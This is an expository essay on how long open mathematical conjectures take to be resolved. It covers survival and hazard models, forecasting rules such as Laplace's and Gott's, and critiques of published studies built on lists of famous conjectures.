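# How long open mathematical conjectures take to be resolved

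## What is being measured: the life of a conjecture

A conjecture is a precisely stated mathematical claim that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It can stay open for a few months or for centuries. Trefethen (2026), in *Reflections on the Millennium Problems*, holds that no other discipline can pose a question and settle it beyond dispute a hundred years later. Trefethen's examples include Fermat's Last Theorem, which Pierre de Fermat wrote down in 1637 and Andrew Wiles proved in 1994, and the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about three-dimensional spaces that was open from 1904 to 2002.

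A conjecture's lifetime is the number of years between its proposal and its resolution, which was 357 years for Fermat's Last Theorem and 98 for the Poincaré conjecture. Several researchers have collected these dates to study how long conjectures usually remain open, and whether the chance of resolution in any given year stays the same as a conjecture ages. Measuring a lifetime requires judgement about which events count as the proposal and the resolution, and about how to treat the many conjectures that are still open.

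### What counts as a resolution

A proof is a chain of logical steps from accepted axioms to the claim. A refutation can be much shorter, because one counterexample is enough. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler conjectured that it takes at least five fifth powers of positive whole numbers to add up to another fifth power, and likewise at least n nth powers for every n above 2. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin refuted this by finding that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, which uses only four. Proof and refutation both count as resolution here, and the time to resolution is the number of years from a conjecture's first statement to its proof or refutation.

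Other outcomes are harder to classify. Georg Cantor's continuum hypothesis of 1878 says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel showed by 1940 that the standard axioms of set theory cannot refute it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they cannot prove it. Logicians call such a claim independent of the axioms. Nobody has resolved the hypothesis by the definition above, but it would be odd to keep counting the years as if those axioms might still settle it. A sensible treatment is to count the 85 years from 1878 to 1963 and stop there, without recording a resolution.

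Partial results do not end a conjecture's waiting time. A Hadamard matrix is a square array of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places, and the conjecture is that one of size 4k exists for every whole number k. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of problems written so that a computer can check proposed proofs, reports that by May 2026 mathematicians had settled every case below k = 167, which was still open. A study of waiting times counts the conjecture as open, just as it would if they had settled only ten cases.

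The wording of a conjecture can also allow an answer that misses the intended question. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) tested an AI model on a hundred conjectures and did not count two of the answers as solutions because they worked only for the statement as written. The study also excluded eight of the hundred because they already had solutions, so a list of open problems may include some that have been solved.

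### When the clock starts and stops

The P versus NP problem is, roughly, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Stephen Cook stated it precisely in 1971, but Gödel had raised a similar question in a letter to John von Neumann on 20 March 1956. According to Urquhart's *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, Gödel's question can be seen as the first formulation of the problem. Johnson (2012) adds that the letter became public only in 1989, and that another mathematician had touched on the same issues in an even earlier private letter. At the end of 2026, the problem's age (the years it has been open so far) is therefore 55 or 70, depending on whether we count from 1971 or 1956. The 1971 date seems better for estimating a yearly chance of success, since hardly anyone could work on the question while it was in a private letter.

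The choice of starting date affects some forecasts. *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (2019), a post on the computer scientist Dick Lipton's blog, applies a rule that a problem observed at a random moment in its life has an even chance of lasting between one-third and three times its present age from that moment. With the 1956 date, the rule gives even odds of a solution between 2040 and 2208. Starting from 1971 instead changes the range to 2035 to 2163 (own calculation).

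It can still be unclear when a conjecture was resolved, even for recent proofs. Johannes Kepler stated in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid stacking, which fills about 74% of it. According to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015), Samuel Ferguson and Thomas Hales established this in 1998 with a proof that relied heavily on computer calculation. The referees struggled to check it, and the full version appeared only in 2006, without their complete certification. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) still lists errata. The 2015 paper reports a proof that software has checked step by step. The team corrected hundreds of small errors and one more serious one, but they checked a reorganised proof, so they do not vouch for every line of the original. The conjecture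 therefore lasted 387, 395 or 404 years, depending on whether one counts to the announcement, the journal publication or the software-checked proof.

Recently, computers have sometimes checked a proof before anyone wrote it up for people to read. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge released a proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each logical step. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules had compiled by 16:43 that day and that an independently written checker had accepted the whole proof by 19:05. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof the next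 day. According to a September 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026), mathematicians now use Lean as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before writing it up.

The Clay Mathematics Institute cannot award its million-dollar prize for the problem before late 2028, because its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years after that, and general acceptance among mathematicians. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, describes "rigorous human understanding" of the proof as the goal still ahead.

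A difference of two years in the resolution date matters much more for a conjecture that lasted five years than for one that lasted 167. The reasonable convention is to use the date the proof was announced, provided later checking confirms it, because the problem had actually been solved by then. The proviso is needed because Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours suffice for any map, for example, stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the gap. Anyone compiling a list in 1885 would have dated the resolution to 1879, 97 years before a correct proof appeared in 1976.

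*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of AI-assisted papers, likewise warns that its count may include apparent resolutions of open problems that later prove mistaken or overlap with earlier work. Sometimes the dates cannot be established. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, started with about 160 conjectures and dropped 16 because they could not determine the year of statement or of resolution.

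### Hazard, survival and half-life

The hazard, λ, is the chance per year that somebody resolves a problem that is still open. The survival function, S(t), is the share of problems still open t years after they were posed. It starts at 1 and never increases.

The simplest assumption is that the hazard never changes. Over a very short time dt, a fraction λ·dt of the problems still open then drop out, so

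S(t + dt) = S(t) · (1 − λ·dt).

Rearranging gives dS/dt = −λS: the curve falls at a rate proportional to its own height. The only such function that starts at 1 is

S(t) = e^(−λt).

This is the constant-hazard model, in which times to resolution follow an exponential distribution. The mean time to resolution is the area under the curve e^(−λt), which is 1/λ. The half-life, the time by which half the problems are resolved, is the t at which e^(−λt) = 1/2, so it equals ln 2/λ, or about 0.69 times the mean.

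If λ is 0.01 a year, the rate that Hisano and Sornette could not reject for their list, the mean time to resolution is 100 years and the half-life is 69. The chance that an open conjecture is resolved in the next ten years is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%, slightly less than 10% because a conjecture can be resolved only once. The mean exceeds the half-life because a few problems last very long: 37% are still open after a century and 5% after three. The model is also memoryless, so a conjecture that has been open for 300 years has the same chance of being resolved in the next decade as one posed last week. Many people find this hard to believe, and real hazard rates may well not be constant.

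### Counting the problems that are still open

A problem still open when a study ends is censored, meaning its time to resolution is known only to be at least its age at that point. In an invented example with eight problems, mathematicians resolved A, C, E and G after 5, 20, 45 and 80 years, while B, D, F and H are still open at ages 10, 30, 60 and 150.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator is the standard way to draw a survival curve from such data. To remain unresolved past age 45, a problem must first get past age 5 and then past age 20, so its chance of doing so is the product of the chances at each step. At each age where a resolution occurs, the estimator multiplies the curve by 1 − d/n, where n is the number of problems still under observation just before that age and d is the number resolved at that age. An open problem counts in n up to its present age and then drops out without lowering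 the curve.

| Age in years | Event | Problems under observation just before | Multiply by | S(t) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A resolved | 8 | 7/8 | 0.875 |
| 10 | B leaves, still open | 7 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 20 | C resolved | 6 | 5/6 | 0.729 |
| 30 | D leaves, still open | 5 | 1 | 0.729 |
| 45 | E resolved | 4 | 3/4 | 0.547 |
| 60 | F leaves, still open | 3 | 1 | 0.547 |
| 80 | G resolved | 2 | 1/2 | 0.273 |
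| 150 | H leaves, still open | 1 | 1 | 0.273 |

The estimated half-life is 80 years, the age at which the curve first drops below one half. The right-hand end of the curve is not very reliable, because only two problems remain at age 80 and a single resolution halves the curve. The method also assumes that problems that leave the sample early have the same prospects as those that stay. This assumption fails if, for example, mathematicians now solve problems faster than they did when the older problems were new.

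If the hazard λ is assumed constant, a quicker estimate is the number of resolutions divided by the total years open. A problem resolved at age t contributes a factor of λe^(−λt) to the probability of the data, and one still open at age t contributes its survival term, e^(−λt). (*Split the Labor* (2026) uses the same method in a model that forecasts when unsettled cases will succeed or fail, so that unresolved cases are not treated as failures.) With d resolutions and T total years, the product is λ^d · e^(−λT), which is largest when λ = d/T. In the example, d = 4 and T = 400, so λ = 0.01, the mean is 100 years and the half-life is 69 years.

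If someone collected only solved problems, the four open ones would be left out. There would still be four resolutions, but the total years would fall to 5 + 20 + 45 + 80 = 150. The estimated hazard would be 0.027, the mean 37.5 years and the half-life 26 years. The estimated chance of a resolution within ten years would rise from 9.5% to 23%. Leaving out open problems always makes resolution look faster than it is, because it removes years of waiting but no resolutions. This is a form of selection bias, the distortion that arises when the problems on a list are not a fair sample of the problems posed.

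One very old problem can distort the results just as much in the opposite direction. The honeycomb conjecture, that regular hexagons divide the plane into equal areas with the least total boundary, dates from at least 36 BCE, according to Lipton's blog, and Hales proved it in 1999. Adding this problem to the example, with its 2,034 years, raises the constant-hazard mean from 100 years to 487 but leaves the Kaplan–Meier half-life at 80 (own calculation). An uncertain ancient date can therefore change the mean substantially without affecting the half-life.

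### Why people want these numbers

People usually study waiting times to forecast when a famous problem will be solved. In a 2010 *New Scientist* article, Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland used the waiting times of 18 solved problems to estimate a roughly 50% chance that P versus NP would be resolved by 2024. Hisano and Sornette took up that question and also asked, more broadly, whether waiting times could measure mathematicians' productivity and how it has changed over history. That is difficult because the number of mathematicians has grown along with the number of conjectures.

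Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a page from the research group AI Impacts, suggests that the time taken to solve mathematical problems may help in forming a prior about the time needed for open theoretical problems in AI, to the extent that the two kinds of problem are similar. A prior is a first guess made before looking at the details. How similar they are is uncertain, because some of the AI problems still lack an exact statement, and a conjecture's age is counted from when it was exactly stated.

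## What different models of waiting predict

Suppose a conjecture has been open for t years, and a forecaster wants the chance that somebody resolves it within the next m years. Under the constant-hazard model, that chance doesn't depend on t. Other models use the conjecture's age, some almost exclusively. P versus NP, which is 55 years old counting from 1971, is a convenient test case.

### Laplace's rule of succession

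The constant-hazard model needs a value for λ, and nobody knows the right value for a single conjecture. Pierre-Simon Laplace addressed this kind of ignorance in the early nineteenth century with a problem about an urn. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) describes his version. The urn holds black and white balls in an unknown proportion. Someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back, and every ball so far has been white. Laplace asked for the chance that the next one is black. For a conjecture, each year is a draw and a black ball is a resolution.

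Laplace treated all proportions as equally likely before the first draw. For a conjecture, this means that the yearly chance of resolution, p, could equally well be anything between 0 and 1. A conjecture with yearly chance p stays open for t years with probability (1 − p)^t, so after t years without success the density of p is proportional to (1 − p)^t, and high values have become unlikely. Averaging p over this density gives a chance of 1/(t + 2) for the coming year. The chance that the conjecture stays open for m more years is a product of yearly chances of failure:

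(t+1)/(t+2) · (t+2)/(t+3) · … · (t+m)/(t+m+1) = (t+1)/(t+m+1).

The chance of resolution within m years is therefore m/(t + m + 1). For P versus NP over the next decade, that is 10/66, or about 15%. The calculation treats the true p as constant, but the forecaster's estimate of it falls because each year of failure is evidence that the problem is hard.

The rule gives a new conjecture a 50% chance of resolution in its first year and a 91% chance in its first ten, which seem far too high for a conjecture that mathematicians think worth naming. Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, makes the same objection about forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. Davidson replaces the 50% with a first-year chance of 1/X, based on comparable cases. In the simplest version, the yearly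 chance after t years without success is 1/(X + t), and the chance of success within the first X years is about 50%. If X is 100, a new conjecture has a 1% chance of resolution in its first year, and a century-old one has a 0.5% chance in its next. These numbers are more believable, but they depend on a choice of X that someone has to make.

Another objection to Laplace's rule is that its answer depends on the unit of time. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022, written for the research group Epoch AI) gives the example of a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. One seismologist counts the decade as a single trial and gets a 2/3 chance of another quiet decade. A colleague counts ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. Their answers differ because they started from different assumptions. Assuming that every probability of an earthquake per decade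 is equally likely implies a 1/2 chance of a quiet decade before any observation, while assuming the same about the probability per year implies 1/11.

With N trials in the decade, the chance of another quiet one is (N + 1)/(2N + 1), which approaches 1/2 as the trials become shorter. Sevilla and Erdil recommend taking this limit. For a conjecture, the chance of staying open for m more years then becomes

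1/(1 + m/t) = t/(t + m),

and the chance of resolution is m/(t + m). For P versus NP this changes the ten-year figure only from 15.2% to 15.4%, so the choice between years and a continuous clock hardly matters for a conjecture that is decades old.

It matters more for young conjectures, where the new formula is no improvement. At t = 0 it predicts certain and immediate resolution. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using it when the period observed is much shorter than the period forecast. They also explain that the formula in effect adds one imaginary success to the record, which makes very low rates unlikely from the outset. It is therefore a poor guide when there is good reason to expect a long wait, as there is for many named conjectures.

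### The random-moment rule

You can also derive the formula t/(t + m) without using hazards. Suppose you come across a conjecture at a random moment in its life, after it has been open for t years. The fraction of its life already past is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so there is an even chance that it lies between a quarter and three-quarters. In that case, the conjecture has between t/3 and 3t years left. The same reasoning gives a chance of t/(t + m) that it lasts at least m more years.

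The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published this rule in 1993. It is best known as the Doomsday argument because Gott applied it to humanity's future. Ord recounts that Gott first used it at the Berlin Wall in 1969, predicting that the wall would stand for another 2.66 to 24 years. It fell 20 years later. Gott also applied the rule to the 44 Broadway plays running on the day his paper appeared. By 2016, 42 of them had closed, all within his 95% intervals.

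*Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, by Dick Lipton and Ken Regan, uses this rule to forecast when P versus NP will be resolved, and also shows how easily the condition of a random encounter fails. Regan learned of the problem in 1979, when Cook's version was eight years old, so the rule would have given him 75% confidence in a solution by 2003. Lipton heard of it within weeks or months of its statement. If that had been a random moment, the problem would have had roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving to 2019, but it was not random, because Lipton worked in the field. Other people may hear of a conjecture only because it has become famous for resisting proof, which is not a random moment either.

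Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, raises a more basic objection, that Gott's rule is correct for a phenomenon whose age you do not know but generally stops being correct once you know the age. In 1999 Caves, a physicist, listed 24 dogs belonging to members of his department and picked the six over ten years old. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age, with odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Under Gott's rule each dog had an even chance of living that long, so the bets should have looked attractive. Gott declined, and by 2008 all six dogs had died.

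In a large sample of dogs of all ages, about half will be in the first half of their lives, as the rule requires. But it gives puppies too little time and old dogs too much, and the errors cancel. Once the age is known, the right procedure is to take the distribution of lifetimes, strike out those shorter than the present age and rescale the rest. In terms of the survival function, the chance of lasting m more years is

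S(t + m)/S(t).

This equals t/(t + m) at every age only if S(t) is proportional to 1/t, a curve with no typical lifetime. Caves concludes that the rule suits only phenomena with no identifiable time scale. Dogs clearly have one, but whether conjectures do is an empirical question. A constant hazard of 1% a year, for example, would give them a time scale of a century.

### More people and better tools

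These calculations all leave out how much work goes into a conjecture. Hisano and Sornette report that after *New Scientist* published its forecast for P versus NP, the magazine ran a reply objecting that the number of mathematicians had grown and their tools had improved. If so, a rate estimated from past centuries might be too low for the next century.

The simplest way to account for the number of people working on a problem, n(t), is to make the hazard proportional to it, so that λ(t) = c·n(t). The survival function is then e^(−cN), where N is the total number of person-years so far. This is the constant-hazard model with person-years in place of years. If the hazard is 1% a year now and the number of people grows by 2% a year, the chance of resolution within 50 years is 58%, compared with 39% if the number stays constant, and the half-life is 44 years instead of 69 (own calculation).

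In this model, a conjecture's prospects change with the calendar date. A conjecture from 1637 and one from 2016 have the same hazard today if they are equally hard and equally many people work on them. Having more mathematicians may not raise the hazard, because they also pose more conjectures. In Hisano and Sornette's data, the number of conjectures grew by about 2% a year, close to the growth rate of the world's population. If the numbers of mathematicians and open conjectures grow at the same rate, the number of people per conjecture stays the same, and only better tools or a concentration of effort on famous problems will raise the hazard.

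A model of unknown difficulty can also measure effort instead of time. In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt assumes that a problem is solved once total effort reaches some threshold, and that nobody knows the threshold even to within a factor of ten. The examples include Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the threshold is equally likely to fall within any doubling of effort between a minimum x and a maximum y, the chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is ln(z/x)/ln(y/x). Going from 100 to 200 person-years then raises the chance of success as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

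If the threshold instead follows a power law, the chance of success per extra unit of effort is α/z after z units without success, where α measures how quickly very large thresholds become rare. With the same effort every year, z is proportional to t and the yearly chance is α/t. For α = 1 this is the random-moment rule again. But suppose effort has been growing at a rate g for a long time. The effort in a single year is then about g times the whole total so far, and the yearly chance is

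(α/z) · gz = αg,

which does not depend on age at all (own calculation). With growth of 2% a year and α = 1/2, it is 1% a year. A steady hazard in the historical record is therefore compatible with old problems being harder than new ones, because the growing effort can make up for the greater difficulty. Ord reaches a matching result from the other direction: uncertainty about the size of a hazard keeps favouring old survivors even if the hazard rises as a power of time, but not if it rises exponentially.

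Davidson accounts for effort in Laplace's rule by counting each fixed percentage increase in researcher-years or in computing power as a trial. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 is 4% when a trial is a calendar year, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computing power. The last two are higher because these inputs were growing fast. For a conjecture, measuring trials by effort instead of calendar years would matter most when many people suddenly start working on it.

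### The conflict at 87 years

Lipton and Regan point out in their post that the constant-hazard model and the random-moment rule cannot both be right. The random-moment rule gives a conjecture of any age a 75% chance of staying open for at least another third of that age. For a conjecture that has been open for 87 years, that is another 29 years. A constant hazard of 1% a year gives a chance of 0.99^29, which is just under 75%, and the corresponding chance is lower for older conjectures. At a hazard of 2% a year, it falls below 75% once a conjecture is 43 years old. For a 100-year-old conjecture, Lipton and Regan compare the chances of lasting another 50 years, which are 66.7% under the random-moment rule and 0.98^50, or 36.4%, under a constant hazard of 2%.

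The comparison at age 100 exaggerates the conflict because it uses a 2% rate, while Hisano and Sornette's fitted hazard was 1%. The 2% curve in their graphs comes from growth in the number of conjectures posed, which limits how many long waits a dataset can contain, and is not an estimate of the hazard. At 1%, a conjecture's chance of staying open another 50 years is 60.5%, fairly close to 66.7% (own calculation).

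The two models give the same chance of a conjecture staying open for another third of its current age when that age is 87, but a different question would give a different age. For example, the hazard at age t is 1/t under the random-moment rule, which matches the constant 1% only at age 100. The models also differ for young conjectures, in the opposite direction from old ones and by much more. A ten-year-old conjecture has a 50% chance of being resolved in the next decade under the random-moment rule, compared with 9.5% under the constant hazard.

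Lipton and Regan conclude that something must invalidate one or both lines of reasoning. Caves's objection explains part of the problem, because the random-moment rule depends on a particular survival curve but gives no reason to believe in it. But the constant-hazard model is also questionable when we apply one rate to a whole list, because this assumes that all the conjectures on it are equally hard.

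### Easy problems leave first

A group's average hazard can fall even though no member's hazard changes. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, illustrate this with released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending falls the longer they have been free. Each of them may be becoming more law-abiding. Or some may be reformed and others incorrigible, all with constant risks, and the rate falls because the incorrigible ones soon go back to prison and leave the group.

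Their worked example has hazards of 6% and 1%, with 80% of the group at the higher rate. For 100 conjectures posed in the same year, this would mean 80 easy ones with a hazard of 6% and 20 hard ones with a hazard of 1% (own calculation).

| Age in years | Easy ones still open | Hard ones still open | Average hazard | Chance of resolution in next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 5.0% | 38% |
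| 25 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 3.7% | 29% |
| 50 | 4.0 | 12.1 | 2.2% | 18% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 7.4 | 1.1% | 10% |

Easy conjectures tend to be resolved first, so a forecaster who cannot tell them from hard ones should lower the odds as a conjecture ages, even though no conjecture has become harder. Someone who followed all 100 conjectures until they were resolved and fitted a single constant hazard would get 3% a year, or a 26% chance of resolution per decade at every age. This is too low for the new conjectures and much too high for the century-old ones.

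Vaupel and Yashin make a similar point about oil. Finding a barrel took more and more drilling over the twentieth century because geologists had found the large, easy fields first, even though they were presumably getting better at the search. Mathematicians could likewise be improving while the remaining old conjectures are resolved less and less often. Demographers still use the idea. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) attributes the fall in death rates during early childhood to the earlier deaths of the most vulnerable children.

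Real conjectures will not come in exactly two grades of difficulty. A convenient way to let the hazard vary continuously is the gamma distribution, whose density is

f(λ) = θ^k · λ^(k−1) · e^(−θλ) / Γ(k).

Here Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1, the average hazard is k/θ, and a smaller k means that problems differ more in difficulty. Averaging the survival term e^(−λt) over all the conjectures gives

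S(t) = ∫ e^(−λt) f(λ) dλ = (θ/(θ + t))^k = (1 + t/θ)^(−k).

Among conjectures still open at age t, the density of λ is proportional to λ^(k−1) · e^(−(θ+t)λ). This is another gamma distribution, with θ + t in place of θ, so their average hazard is k/(θ + t), which falls as t increases.

The two models in the Lipton–Regan conflict are extreme cases of this formula. If k and θ are very large and their ratio is fixed, all problems are about equally hard and k/(θ + t) stays near k/θ for a very long time, which gives the constant-hazard model. If k = 1 and the conjecture is much older than θ, the hazard is close to 1/t, as in the random-moment rule. Davidson's version of Laplace's rule, which gives a yearly chance of 1/(X + t), is the case k = 1 and θ = X. The disagreement is therefore about how much conjectures differ in difficulty, though settling it need not give a number between the two models'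 predictions.

The table compares the chance of resolution within the next ten years under a constant hazard of 1% and under a mixture with k = 1 and θ = 69, which has the same half-life (own calculation).

| Model | Age 10 | Age 50 | Age 100 | Age 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard of 1% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Laplace's rule with yearly trials | 48% | 16% | 9.0% | 3.2% |
| Random-moment rule and time-invariant Laplace | 50% | 17% | 9.1% | 3.2% |
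| Gamma mixture with a half-life of 69 years | 11% | 7.7% | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| Hazard of 1% now, rising 2% a year | 10.5% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 10.5% |

The mixture is more pessimistic than the random-moment rule at every age, most of all for young conjectures, because it does not assume that a new problem may well be resolved within days. It seems the most reasonable default of the five, since mathematicians pose problems of very different difficulty, but the values of k and θ used here are only illustrative.

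Ord shows that the average hazard keeps falling forever only if some problems have hazards arbitrarily close to zero. Otherwise it levels off at the lowest hazard in the group, as it does near 1% in the two-group example. For conjectures, the lowest hazard may be exactly zero, because some may be independent of the axioms without anyone knowing it, as the continuum hypothesis once was. If we add one such problem to the 100 in the example, it is one of fewer than four still open after 200 years.

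### What would tell the models apart

The most direct test is to list open conjectures with their ages and count how many are resolved over the next decade. Under a constant hazard, the share resolved should be the same in every age group. Under the random-moment rule, it should fall from half of the ten-year-old conjectures to about 3% of the 300-year-old ones. Under a mixture, it should fall more gently.

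If effort or tools matter, conjectures of the same age should be resolved at different rates in different periods. One test would be to compare conjectures that were 50 years old in 1900 with those that were 50 years old in 2000, and see which group had more resolved over the following ten years. A difference would suggest that the date matters, whether because there were more mathematicians or because they had better methods. The AI systems that began resolving conjectures in 2025 and 2026 would count as a change of this kind. Separating the two explanations would require records of the person-years spent on each conjecture, and few such records exist.

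It is harder to tell a mixture of easy and hard conjectures from a hazard that falls for each conjecture, for example because people lose interest and move to other problems. The two can produce identical survival curves. Ord notes that one could distinguish them by inspecting each object closely or by running the same object many times. Researchers can't rerun the history of a conjecture, but they could inspect new conjectures by having experts rate their difficulty. They could then check whether the hazard still falls with age among conjectures with the same rating. If the ratings are good and the fall disappears, differing difficulty was probably the cause.

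The oldest conjectures are the most useful for choosing a survival curve. During the first hundred years, the curves for a constant hazard of 1% and for the gamma mixture in the table never differ by more than about 4 percentage points. Hisano and Sornette's dataset has 144 conjectures, and with that many, random variation in the share still open is also about 4 points around the half-life, so it is not surprising that they could not separate an exponential distribution from three alternatives. After 200 years, the constant hazard leaves 14% of conjectures open and the mixture 26%, and after 300 years, 5% and 19% (own calculation).

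The same difficulty arises in data on AI agents. The evaluation group METR measures how long a task these agents can complete, and Ord had earlier proposed that an agent's chance of failing per minute of work, its hazard, is constant. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) revises that view based on a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, in which the hazard fell as tasks went on for every model tested. Two curves with falling hazards fitted the data about equally well, but one gave an estimate twenty times shorter than the other for the length of task that an agent completes 99% of the time.

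Data on conjectures that were resolved quickly would also help to choose between the models. In the example with easy and hard problems, mathematicians resolve 67 of the 100 within 25 years, whereas a constant hazard of 3% predicts 53. But lists of famous conjectures leave out most of the quick ones. If a list includes only problems that stayed open for decades, it misses the early fall in the hazard, and the remaining data can look like a constant hazard even if the full set of conjectures varied widely in difficulty. This could explain the exponential curve that Bergal found for remembered conjectures.

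That leaves the old problems, and there are few of them. If the number of new conjectures has always grown by 2% a year, only 14% of all those ever posed are more than a century old, and only one in 400 is more than three centuries old (own calculation). People may remember the oldest ones because they took so long to resolve.

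## Studies of lists of famous conjectures

Four studies have tried to measure how long conjectures take to be resolved, each using conjectures that somebody had already thought worth recording. Two estimated the chance that an open conjecture is resolved in a given year, one at 1% and the other at 0.6%. The third was a magazine forecast for P versus NP, and the fourth tested whether mathematicians have become faster at resolving conjectures. The studies' results differ less than their methods, partly because some of the errors bias them in opposite directions.

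### A magazine forecast from 18 problems

Arbesman and Courtland published their forecast for P versus NP in December 2010, in a set of *New Scientist* articles that used measures of past progress to predict future discoveries. According to Hisano and Sornette, the forecast was based on an approximate cumulative distribution of the 18 waiting times, a curve showing the share of problems solved within any given number of years. The forecast gave a roughly 50% chance of a solution by 2024.

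Readers argued about the forecast on the magazine's website. One objected that the method looked only at solved problems, which leaves out the long waits still in progress. Another defended the method. The magazine then printed a more formal reply in February 2011 by D. Bolton, who argued that using a single distribution of waiting times assumes a stationary process, one that works the same way in every period. The growing number of mathematicians and their better tools make that assumption doubtful for mathematics.

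Both objections are correct in principle, but the first matters much more for a forecast that looks only 14 years ahead. The forecast also has a third problem, which neither objection covers, in how it treats the years already past.

### Hisano and Sornette's 144 conjectures

Hisano and Sornette wanted a larger sample that included open problems. They took Wikipedia's January 2012 list of conjectures and looked up when each was stated and resolved, going back to the original source where they could. Of the 144 conjectures with usable dates, 60 had been proved or disproved and 84 were still open. They admit they cannot show that the list is representative. They defend it by citing a comparison that found Wikipedia about as accurate as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, but accurate entries do not make the list a representative sample.

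The number of conjectures on the list grew by about 2% a year between 1850 and 2000. Such a list contains many young conjectures, and mathematicians have had little time to resolve those. The raw times to resolution therefore look shorter than they should, and Hisano and Sornette could not simply fit a curve to them. Instead they simulated the whole process. They generated dates of statement at a rate growing by 2% a year, drew a time to resolution for each imaginary conjecture from a candidate distribution, and compared the results with the real list. They adjusted each candidate to match two things: the observed spread of times, and a ratio of 42 resolved conjectures to 80 open ones. (That ratio is apparently what remained of the original 60 and 84 after they had removed all times under 20 years, where they suspected that the list was least complete.)

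They tried four families of distributions: the exponential, which is the constant-hazard model; the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve; the inverse Gaussian, which describes how long a randomly drifting quantity takes to reach a fixed level; and the Burr, which has an especially long tail. The exponential, with a hazard of 0.01 a year, fitted slightly better than the long-tailed distributions, but the differences were not significant, and they chose it mainly because it was the simplest. About half a dozen resolved conjectures still departed clearly from this model.

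The rejected candidates' predictions matter to anyone who wants to use the result for forecasting. The table gives these predictions for three of the four, using the parameters that Hisano and Sornette report (own calculation).

| Fitted distribution | Half-life | Mean | Still open after 100 years | Still open after 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 69 years | 100 years | 37% | 5% |
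| Lognormal | 67 years | 137 years | 37% | 11% |
| Inverse Gaussian | 60 years | 72 years | 20% | 0.3% |

The fitted half-lives are similar, so the data give some indication of how long a typical conjecture on this list stays open. They provide very little information about the old ones, because the list was too short to choose between a fit that leaves about one conjecture in nine open after three centuries and another that leaves one in 300.

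The journal version, *Challenges to the Assessment of Time-to-Proof of Mathematical Conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2013), has a more cautious title than the preprint but the same abstract, including the hazard of 0.01 a year and the mean of 100 years. Hisano and Sornette also write there that the process is too unsteady and the data too few "to allow for a meaningful conclusion", which people who quote the 1% usually leave out. They claim only that they could not reject such a hazard.

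### Where the 1% comes from

The figure owes surprisingly little to how long any particular conjecture took. Suppose that the number of new conjectures has been growing at a rate a for a long time and that the hazard is a constant λ. For every conjecture posed this year, e^(−aτ) conjectures were posed τ years ago, and a fraction e^(−λτ) of those are still open. Adding up over all past years gives

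all conjectures: ∫ e^(−aτ) dτ = 1/a,

open conjectures: ∫ e^(−aτ) · e^(−λτ) dτ = 1/(a + λ).

The open share is therefore a/(a + λ) and the resolved share is λ/(a + λ). Dividing one by the other gives

resolved/open = λ/a, or λ = a · (resolved/open).

With a = 0.02 and the simulation's ratio of 42 to 80, λ is 0.0105, almost exactly the published value. Using the full list's ratio of 60 to 84 raises λ to 0.014 and lowers the mean time to resolution from 95 years to 70 (own calculation).

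So the 1% hazard estimate is mostly the growth rate multiplied by the ratio of resolved to open conjectures on a Wikipedia page. That ratio depends on what the page's editors found interesting. If they had listed twice as many open problems and the same resolved ones, the estimate would have halved, even though mathematicians were working at the same speed. Even without this bias, chance variation in samples of 42 and 80 conjectures allows a mean resolution time of about 66 to 138 years (own calculation).

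The cut at 20 years provides a check on the model. The times to resolution of the resolved conjectures have a density proportional to e^(−aτ) · λe^(−λτ), because only conjectures posed long ago can have taken a long time to resolve, and fewer were posed then. The ages of the open conjectures have a density proportional to e^(−aτ) · e^(−λτ). Both distributions are therefore exponential with rate a + λ, or 3% a year, so removing everything under 20 years should remove 45% of each group and leave the ratio between them unchanged. If 42 resolved and 80 open conjectures remained, the cut removed 18 of the 60 resolved ones, or 30%, and only 4 of the 84 open ones, or 5%, where the model predicts about 38 (own calculation). So few open conjectures were removed because most of those posed after 1992 had not become well known enough for the list.

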